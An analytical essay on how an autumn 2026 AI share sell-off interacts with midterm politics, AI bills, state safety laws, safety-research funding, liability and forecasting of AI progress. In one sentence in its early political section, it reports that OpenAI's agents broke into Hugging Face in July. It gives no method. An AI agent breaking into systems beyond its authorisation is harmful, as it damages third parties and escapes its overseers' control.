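Public concern about AI was high during the autumn sell-off. A Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) found that 73% of Americans thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society, and 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to workers. In the November 3 midterms, voters passed at least 44 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CBS News' *AI data center backlash fuels votes for change*. Other trackers counted the measures differently but also found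 that nearly all of them passed.

The Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) cites a count by the research project Data Center Watch in which 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation of data centres. Twelve of them supported bans or moratoriums.

It is less clear how much AI decided the elections. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues "major" while ranking only one first.

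Politicians had begun to act before AI shares fell. The Nasdaq Composite didn't peak until October 6, but in April Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the model's abilities alarmed federal officials, and that President Trump signed an order on testing new models in June. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, members of Congress proposed several bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all called for slower development. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax".

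These events look more like the warning shot that Ellen didn't want to rely on. A frightening model and a real break-in got legislators' attention while the industry was still at its richest.

The elections then sped up a fall in share prices that had already begun. ITWeb's *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* notes that chip shares had fallen 20% before the vote. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors feared the Democrats' victory would stall the construction of data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the new American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Todd and Ellen predicted how a crash would affect politics, but here politics also affected the market.

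Congress did not lose interest once prices had fallen. By early December it had three major bills on advanced AI before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department:

| Bill | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government staff working inside AI companies | Block a release, or limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities |
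| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act can be roughly compared before and after the sell-off. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the package it came from would have replaced the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the credibility argument, though the elections explain the change at least as well as the fall in prices does. The revision may also have lost the bill some support, since the Republican who co-led the original has not formally joined the new version.

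None of the three is close to becoming law. In *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble*, the economists Bertoldi and Buti (2026) point out that a bill normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats have. Trump has also threatened to veto laws regulating AI. Bertoldi and Buti expect more action from the states, where new governors can restrict data centres without waiting for Congress.

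The industry lost political influence, as Ellen predicted, but not for lack of money. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and OpenAI's president, began 2026 with $70 million in cash. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the two largest networks of AI funds spent $50.7 million on the primaries, then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They held back once they saw how unpopular data centres and AI had become.

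AI money also went to both sides of the debate over regulation. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First, a fund that supports more regulation, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. A crash that ruined every AI company would therefore cut funding for some campaigns for stricter rules too.

The autumn of 2026 is only a partial test of either argument. Todd and Leicht worried that people would take a crash as proof that AI had been overhyped, which was hard to believe while models kept getting stronger. Ellen's argument requires companies to be short of money, and the largest ones were still increasing their spending. The bills also appeared within weeks of the worst of the selling, while Todd was thinking of a loss of interest that could last years.

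A long investment crash could weaken the pressure to regulate AI. Many voters were angry about the effect of data centres on electricity prices and water supplies. If companies stopped building them, voters would have fewer new projects to oppose, and towns that had lost construction jobs might welcome the next one. Trump has argued that strict regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy. Politicians would probably take that argument more seriously if some of the companies were already failing.

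### Money for safety research

Todd also warned that a crash would reduce donations to safety research, because many of the donors own AI shares. One of the largest funders, Coefficient Giving, gets much of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to AI safety, global health and other causes since 2014.

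Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 60% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% of its wealth each year. If AI shares fall by half and its other investments fall by a fifth, it has $6.2 billion left. At the same rate, its annual giving drops from $500 million to $310 million. It could keep giving $500 million by raising the rate to about 8%, but only if its managers were willing to use up the money faster.

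Some donors who fund AI safety deliberately hold AI shares because, if AI advances quickly, the shares should rise and provide more money when safety work is most urgent. If AI disappoints, the donors lose money, but the danger is also smaller. This strategy works only as long as share prices track AI progress. A crash caused by debt or interest rates could cut safety budgets while AI kept advancing as fast as before.

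So far, the sell-off has not made the biggest potential donors poorer. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a gift worth $112 billion at the November listing price. It was worth about $100 billion when the shares hit their low on November 25, and about $165 billion eight days later. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had estimated it at $37.8 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund.

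Safety researchers cannot count on this money yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so a crash before then would shrink what they could donate. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders made their promises voluntarily and can withdraw them. Much of the money may also go to global health or animal welfare. The listing has increased what donors could give, but that is not evidence that safety groups have received more since October.

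It would also make safety research more dependent on one company. A group that expected large gifts of Anthropic shares would have a reason to hesitate before campaigning for a law that could halve their value. If the shares fell anyway, many groups would lose funding at the same time and have few other donors. Todd thought such cuts could set off a spiral in which cancelled projects would hurt morale and lead to public quarrels, and the quarrels would attract more hostile coverage.

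### Which rules would last

Voluntary promises are the easiest to abandon when money runs short. In early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time, then cut the work short to save money.

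Trump's June order on testing also depends on companies' goodwill. In it, he asks them to give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, and the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. The White House delayed signing because it feared slowing American companies down, so competition can weaken a voluntary rule even in a boom.

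Laws already in force still apply when share prices fall. California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to the news site The Paypers. An Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reports that it will require annual independent audits from 2028.

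Publishing a plan and reporting incidents cost little, so companies could keep doing both in a downturn. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and OpenAI earns that much in less than 11 minutes. The $500 million revenue threshold could exempt a struggling company just as it became more tempted to take risks. A small firm that bought a powerful model from a bankrupt laboratory might never reach the threshold.

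A future Congress could override the state laws, as the summer's proposals would have done. States also have to pay officials to enforce these laws, which is harder when a recession reduces tax revenue. New federal laws would be vulnerable for longer. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would give struggling companies time to ask for exemptions or delays.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, needs less public money because victims bring the cases themselves. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. But liability deters a company only if it has something to lose. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A company with $20 billion in assets could have to pay the full amount, so its expected cost is $100 million. It would save money by spending $50 million on a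 safeguard that removed the risk.

If a crash reduced the same company's assets to $2 billion, it couldn't pay more than that. Its expected cost would fall to $20 million, and the safeguard would no longer be worth buying, even though the law and the danger hadn't changed. To keep the deterrent working, a government could require developers to buy insurance before they release a model. The insurer would then have $10 billion at stake and a good reason to insist on the safeguard.

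## Whether consolidation makes AI's future harder to foresee, and whether that is itself a danger

An insurer can't price a policy against AI disasters without estimating how likely they are, and legislators can't write a useful rule without some idea of what AI will be able to do when the rule takes effect. Both jobs would become harder if a downturn made AI less predictable, but the best-known theory of how technologies mature implies that outsiders should find an industry easier to predict as it settles down.

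### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a professor at the University of Aston in Britain, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life, when changing it would be easy. By the time people discover the bad effects, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He called this the "dilemma of control", as Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) recounts.

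*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that late attempts to control a technology often fail because people have acquired an interest in keeping things as they are. For example, a hospital that has trained its staff to work with one AI model has a reason to oppose a rule that would force it to switch.

If Collingridge was right, consolidation after a downturn should make AI easier to predict and harder to control. That would support the claim that AI becomes more dangerous but undermine the claim that it becomes less predictable. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* cautions that the contrast between emerging and mature technologies is weaker than it sounds, because the dangers of a mature technology may only seem to be under control.

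### How a market locks in

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a market can become locked into one technology without anybody planning it. In his model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

A customer who prefers A gets a + r·n_A from choosing A and b + r·n_B from choosing B, where a is greater than b, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier customers who chose A and B, and r is the benefit that each earlier customer adds. She will still choose B if its lead in earlier customers, n_B − n_A, is more than (a − b)/r.

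Suppose customers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each customer values their favourite at $10 more than the other, and each earlier customer adds $1 to the value of the technology they chose. Once B is ahead by 11 customers, even people who prefer A will choose B, so B's lead keeps growing. Before that, the lead moves up and down at random. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning. If A gets ahead by five customers, its chance rises to 73%, and at 11 it is certain to win. Because early luck decides the outcome, the winner may be the technology that would have served people worse in the long run.

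The market in this example locks in after 121 customers on average. If each earlier customer added only 10 cents, the decisive lead would be 101 customers and lock-in would take 10,201 on average. Developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, so that market probably resembles the slower case. A company that has built its products and staff training around one model is closer to the faster case.

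A simpler model, the Pólya urn, shows both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of blue balls eventually settles near a fixed value. At the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If the first 100 draws happen to split evenly, the urn holds 51 balls of each colour and the standard deviation of the final share falls to 5 percentage points.

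The last column of the table shows how much an outsider could change the result by adding ten blue balls.

| Balls in the urn | Standard deviation of the final blue share | Average final blue share after adding ten blue balls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 0.29 | 92% |
| 5 red, 5 blue | 0.15 | 75% |
| 51 red, 51 blue | 0.05 | 54% |

Suppose the balls stand for customers' commitments to two kinds of AI. A downturn could make the future easier to predict if customers of failed companies moved to the survivors and built more on their models. But if a crash led customers to abandon most of what they had built, leaving only five balls of each colour, the uncertainty would triple, and governments would find it easier to influence the outcome.

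However, no new colour ever enters the urn, whereas a neglected AI design can return and beat the established one, as neural networks did in 2012. Lock-in therefore makes the near future more predictable but does not rule out a later surprise.

### A settled design with new uses

The uses of an AI design can multiply even after it becomes dominant, so knowing which design will win isn't enough to predict what people will do with it. A model that can work with ten outside tools can combine them in 45 different pairs, while one that can work with 100 can combine them in 4,950. Most combinations will be useless, but nobody can test them all in advance.

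A survey of 421 people shows how forecasts of AI's abilities can be better than forecasts of its effects. Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked them what would happen that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but they underestimated progress in cybersecurity by 20 percentage points.

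Their forecasts of events outside the tests were worse. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would start rating as "high" the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, but it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real figure.

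Some of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. But even if the respondents had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected very rapid progress, so their low revenue forecasts did not come from a belief that AI was overhyped.

This was a single year in the middle of a boom, so it is weak evidence about whether a downturn would make uses harder to predict. It does show that a slowdown in new abilities wouldn't be enough to make AI's effects predictable, because people would keep finding new uses for existing models if those models kept getting cheaper.

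### What outsiders can see

Forecasters also need to know what AI can do now. If ten laboratories each publish an independent estimate of the best achievable performance, and each estimate is typically off by 20%, their average will be off by about 6%. With two laboratories, the error will be about 14%. Real laboratories use similar methods and make some of the same mistakes, so losing a few of them would increase the error by less than this. But a company with few rivals also has less reason to publish results to attract researchers or impress investors.

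Even during the boom, outsiders could not see everything. In November 2026 METR, a research group that measures AI's abilities, estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The website Globaia reports that METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. Someone who looked only at public models would have underestimated the acceleration. METR warned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Anthropic had also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe.

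Having fewer companies could make inspection easier, though. A regulator with 20 expert inspectors could send ten to each of two laboratories, but only one to each of 20. Consolidation would then leave the regulator better informed, even though the public would know less. If no regulator had the right to inspect the laboratories, only the companies would know what was happening inside them.

### Whether booms and busts are chaotic

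The cycle of boom and bust might itself be impossible to predict for long. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, explore this with a mathematical model. For a single technology, it tracks supply (x), demand (y) and investment (z), and a dash marks the rate at which each changes:

x′ = bz − dx

y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

z′ = αxy − cz

Investment creates supply at rate b, and supply wears out at rate d. Demand grows at rate r towards the market's capacity, u, but falls as customers buy. Those sales attract more investment, which fades at rate c. The number α measures how quickly supply meets demand and how strongly the resulting sales attract investors.

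A boom can turn into a bust because investment takes time to become supply. Investors respond to strong sales, but by the time their money has produced more goods, many customers may already have what they wanted. Investment and supply then fall until demand recovers. With the values Roman and Bertolotti chose, the industry dies out if α is below 0.001 and settles into a steady state if α is between 0.001 and 0.005. If α is higher, the industry goes through regular cycles, which would be fairly easy to forecast.

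The cycles can become irregular when Roman and Bertolotti link ten technologies, each connected to about five others. Demand for one technology can then enlarge the markets for its neighbours, at a speed set by a second number, σ. With α at 0.001, the network settles down if σ is 0.001 but becomes chaotic if σ is 0.005, meaning that tiny initial differences grow exponentially. Two simulations whose initial demand differed by 0.01 soon followed quite different paths.

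In the chaotic case, the gap between two simulations doubles about every 700 units of the model's time. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by about 2,300 units, and each further tenfold improvement would add the same amount. Nobody can convert these units into years, because Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's values to illustrate the behaviour, not to match a real industry.

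Chaos is more likely in this model when a few technologies have most of the connections. The network then becomes chaotic at lower levels of α or σ, because a boom in one hub spreads to the technologies connected to it. Roman and Bertolotti think the consolidation of technology platforms could have the same effect. But the hubs in their model are technologies, not companies, so their result applies better to an industry in which everyone depends on one AI model or chip than to one that merely has few companies.

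A downturn might also make investors more cautious, which would lower α and make chaos less likely. Roman and Bertolotti don't estimate whether this would outweigh the effect of consolidation. They recommend slower investment, more public funding during slumps, and open standards that spread connections more evenly. The last recommendation carries a risk, because open standards could also speed up diffusion, which can produce chaos in their combined model.

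The evidence that real markets work this way is thin. Roman and Bertolotti compare their simulations with a record of 6.1 million sales of NFTs, which are digital certificates of ownership. Graphs of the two look alike, but a series of unexpected news stories could produce an equally jagged graph without any chaos. Demand in the model also eventually collapses to zero, which did not happen in either AI winter.

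Even if the economic model is right, it concerns money and demand rather than the behaviour of AI systems. Engineers could predict next year's AI models quite well even if investors could not predict next year's share prices. In the autumn of 2026, AI models kept improving while share prices swung wildly.

### Whether data centres narrow the future

The buildings left over from a boom could make the future more predictable by limiting what people can do next. Kayser-Bril (2026) suggests in *Maybe there is no AI bubble* that this might already be happening. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. If AI is only a bubble, he writes, the future remains "wide open", as it did after the dot-com crash, when people built things as different as Wikipedia and new surveillance technology.

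But he suspects that governments would rescue AI companies because generative AI is useful for monitoring what people write and say. Data centres would then survive as part of a surveillance state, even if consumers didn't want the products. He compares this to the spread of cars in central Europe. Until the 1930s, many people there considered cars dangerous and saw them as symbols of rich city-dwellers' contempt for the poor. Political and industrial leaders then built motorways, offered tax incentives and dismantled the alternatives, until living without a car became almost impossible.

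He offers this as a suspicion, and part of his case has weakened since March 2026. He argued that AI was unlikely to repay its costs as a consumer product, but by July OpenAI and Anthropic were together bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. That shows that many customers want the products, though not that the companies are profitable. Data centres also constrain the future less than motorways do, because their chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years and can run almost any kind of model until then.

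Political habits could outlast the chips. If police forces and ministries came to rely on AI surveillance, they would keep paying for new equipment. Outsiders could then predict AI's future quite accurately and still have good reason to fear it. In Kayser-Bril's scenario, the future is more dangerous because it is less open.

### How well people have forecast AI

Past forecasts are more direct evidence of how predictable AI is and when predictions fail. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts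 had given it 8.6%.

The participants expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology. Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that simply extended the existing trend.

Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the trend changes, as the trend in AI did in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on a combined index of benchmarks became 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete became 40% faster that October. Such a change is hard to recognise, even afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examines four measures and finds an acceleration in three. On the fourth, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't focused on in recent training.

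*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most forecasters, but still too cautious. He says this was partly because he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he predicted progress about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

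| Who made the forecast, and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI completes 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The forecasts in the table come from different groups, so they can't show exactly how errors changed over time. The first group made good forecasts soon after the trend changed, perhaps because most of its members already expected rapid progress. But Todd's experience suggests that errors grow when a trend changes and shrink once people recognise the new one. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his assumptions at the end of 2025.

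Other forecasters were still underestimating progress in 2026. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI had nearly reached the experts' forecast for December before the survey closed in May.

The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

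A few people made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be faster than it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The annual *State of AI Report* has had mixed results, counting 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as fully correct and another 13 as partly correct.

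Long-range forecasts were already very uncertain during the boom. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming they would, the expert gave a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A downturn would have to make the future very hard to foresee for forecasts to be more uncertain than these.

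A downturn would probably change the trend in AI progress at least twice, once when funding fell and again when it recovered. Suppose AI can complete three-hour tasks at the start of a crash, and forecasters don't know whether this length will keep doubling every four months or slow to doubling once a year. After one year, AI would be able to complete 24-hour tasks in the first case and six-hour tasks in the second. Someone who predicted 12 hours would be wrong by a factor of two either way. After two years, a similar middle forecast of 48 hours would be wrong by a factor of four.

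In the middle of a long slump, forecasters would have learned the new trend and might do better than they did in the boom. Their worst errors would come when the slump began and when it ended. But the 2024 change was an acceleration, and nobody has comparable forecasts from a time when AI progress suddenly slowed.

AI systems may help with some of this forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But people preparing for a downturn need answers to conditional questions, such as how AI's abilities would change if investment fell by half. The systems that the Forecasting Research Institute tested about a year earlier did much worse on such questions. Experts thought newer systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

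### Does unpredictable mean dangerous?

Even if a downturn made AI less predictable, the surprises could be good. Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem. In 2000 James Lenman argued that people can't know whether an action will do more good than harm, because its effects continue for centuries and the person deciding can foresee almost none of them. He took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that an action is right or wrong because of its consequences.

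In *Cluelessness*, Greaves uses the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes other people's movements and eventually affects which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants might be a dictator. The actual good and bad effects of these changes won't cancel out. If an action had 10,000 further effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or harm, the total would typically be about 80 units from zero. That could easily outweigh the good of helping someone across a road.

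But the unknown effects can cancel out in expectation. As far as anyone can tell, helping the old lady is no more likely to lead to a dictator than not helping her. Greaves therefore argues that a person can ignore these effects when deciding what to do. The same applies to some of the uncertainty about a downturn. Selling AI shares on Monday instead of Tuesday might set off events that end in disaster, but waiting until Tuesday might do so just as easily.

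This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the idea that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no evidence favouring one over another. The principle can give contradictory answers. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, dividing the options into "red" and "not red" gives a 50% chance of red, but dividing them into ten colours gives 10%. Likewise, dividing AI's possible futures into "disaster" and "no disaster" doesn't justify a 50% chance of disaster. Greaves thinks the principle still works when the possibilities mirror each other exactly. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) defends the principle on the grounds that nobody could make practical decisions without it.

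Greaves contrasts these simple cases with complex ones, in which there are reasons to expect an action's unknown effects to be good and different reasons to expect them to be bad. Her main example is distributing bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that is good or bad in the long run. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

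The choice between a downturn and a continued boom is a complex case. A downturn could delay AI development and give safety researchers more time, but it could also leave companies short of money and lead them to cut testing. These effects differ in cause and size, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

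One response Greaves explores is to use a range of reasonable probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose one reasonable estimate is that a downturn would cut the risk of disaster by a tenth, and another is that it would raise the risk by a twentieth. Under a liberal rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so a government could either try to prevent the downturn or let it happen. Under a stricter rule, an option is acceptable only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so neither choice would be acceptable. Under either rule, uncertainty alone does not make the downturn the more dangerous option.

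### When a bad outcome can't be undone

Unpredictability is itself dangerous when one bad surprise can cause a permanent catastrophe. Suppose society has a safety margin of three points, which rises or falls by one point each year with equal probability, and a permanent catastrophe occurs if the margin ever reaches zero. The chance of this within ten years is about 34%. If the margin moved by only half a point each year, the chance would be less than 7%. The average yearly change is zero in both cases, but the bigger swings make catastrophe about five times as likely.

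Unpredictability can be an advantage when people can undo their mistakes. An AI product with an equal chance of bringing $10 million in benefits or causing $10 million in harm is worth nothing on average. But if its users can withdraw it after the first $1 million of harm, its average value rises to $4.5 million, because they limit the loss and keep the full benefit. It might then be worth more than a safe, predictable product.

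This argument is limited because good outcomes can be permanent too. A wider range of possible outcomes could also raise the chance that safety researchers find a lasting solution to alignment. Irreversibility is a reason to fear uncertainty only if the permanent harms are more likely or larger than the permanent benefits. Human extinction is the clearest example of such a harm, since it would also rule out any later good surprises.

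Forecasting errors can do harm even without a permanent catastrophe if protection takes time to build. Suppose engineers need two years to secure hospitals and power stations against a new kind of AI attack, and they start two years before they expect it. If the attack comes a year late, they have spent some money too early, but if it comes a year early, the hospitals and power stations are exposed for a year. Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 mostly made the more dangerous mistake of expecting progress to be slower than it was.

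How much unpredictability matters therefore depends on what is uncertain. Uncertainty about which of two similar companies will survive a shakeout is mostly harmless, since the surprise could be good or bad and customers can adapt. It is much worse not to know whether an unreleased model can hack into power stations, because the harm could be lasting and people need to prepare for it in advance.

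Consolidation can turn the first kind of uncertainty into the second. If a model turns out to be bad, customers can recover if they can switch to another. If they have all built their systems around it and its rivals have gone, the same surprise will do more damage and take longer to fix. This could happen even if consolidation made surprises less common, as Collingridge's theory implies.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and correct. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* applies his ideas to modern debates about responsible innovation. For AI, his advice might mean testing a second model regularly and keeping staff who can do the work without either model. But a spare model and extra staff cost money every year, and a hospital trying to survive a recession may decide it can't afford them.
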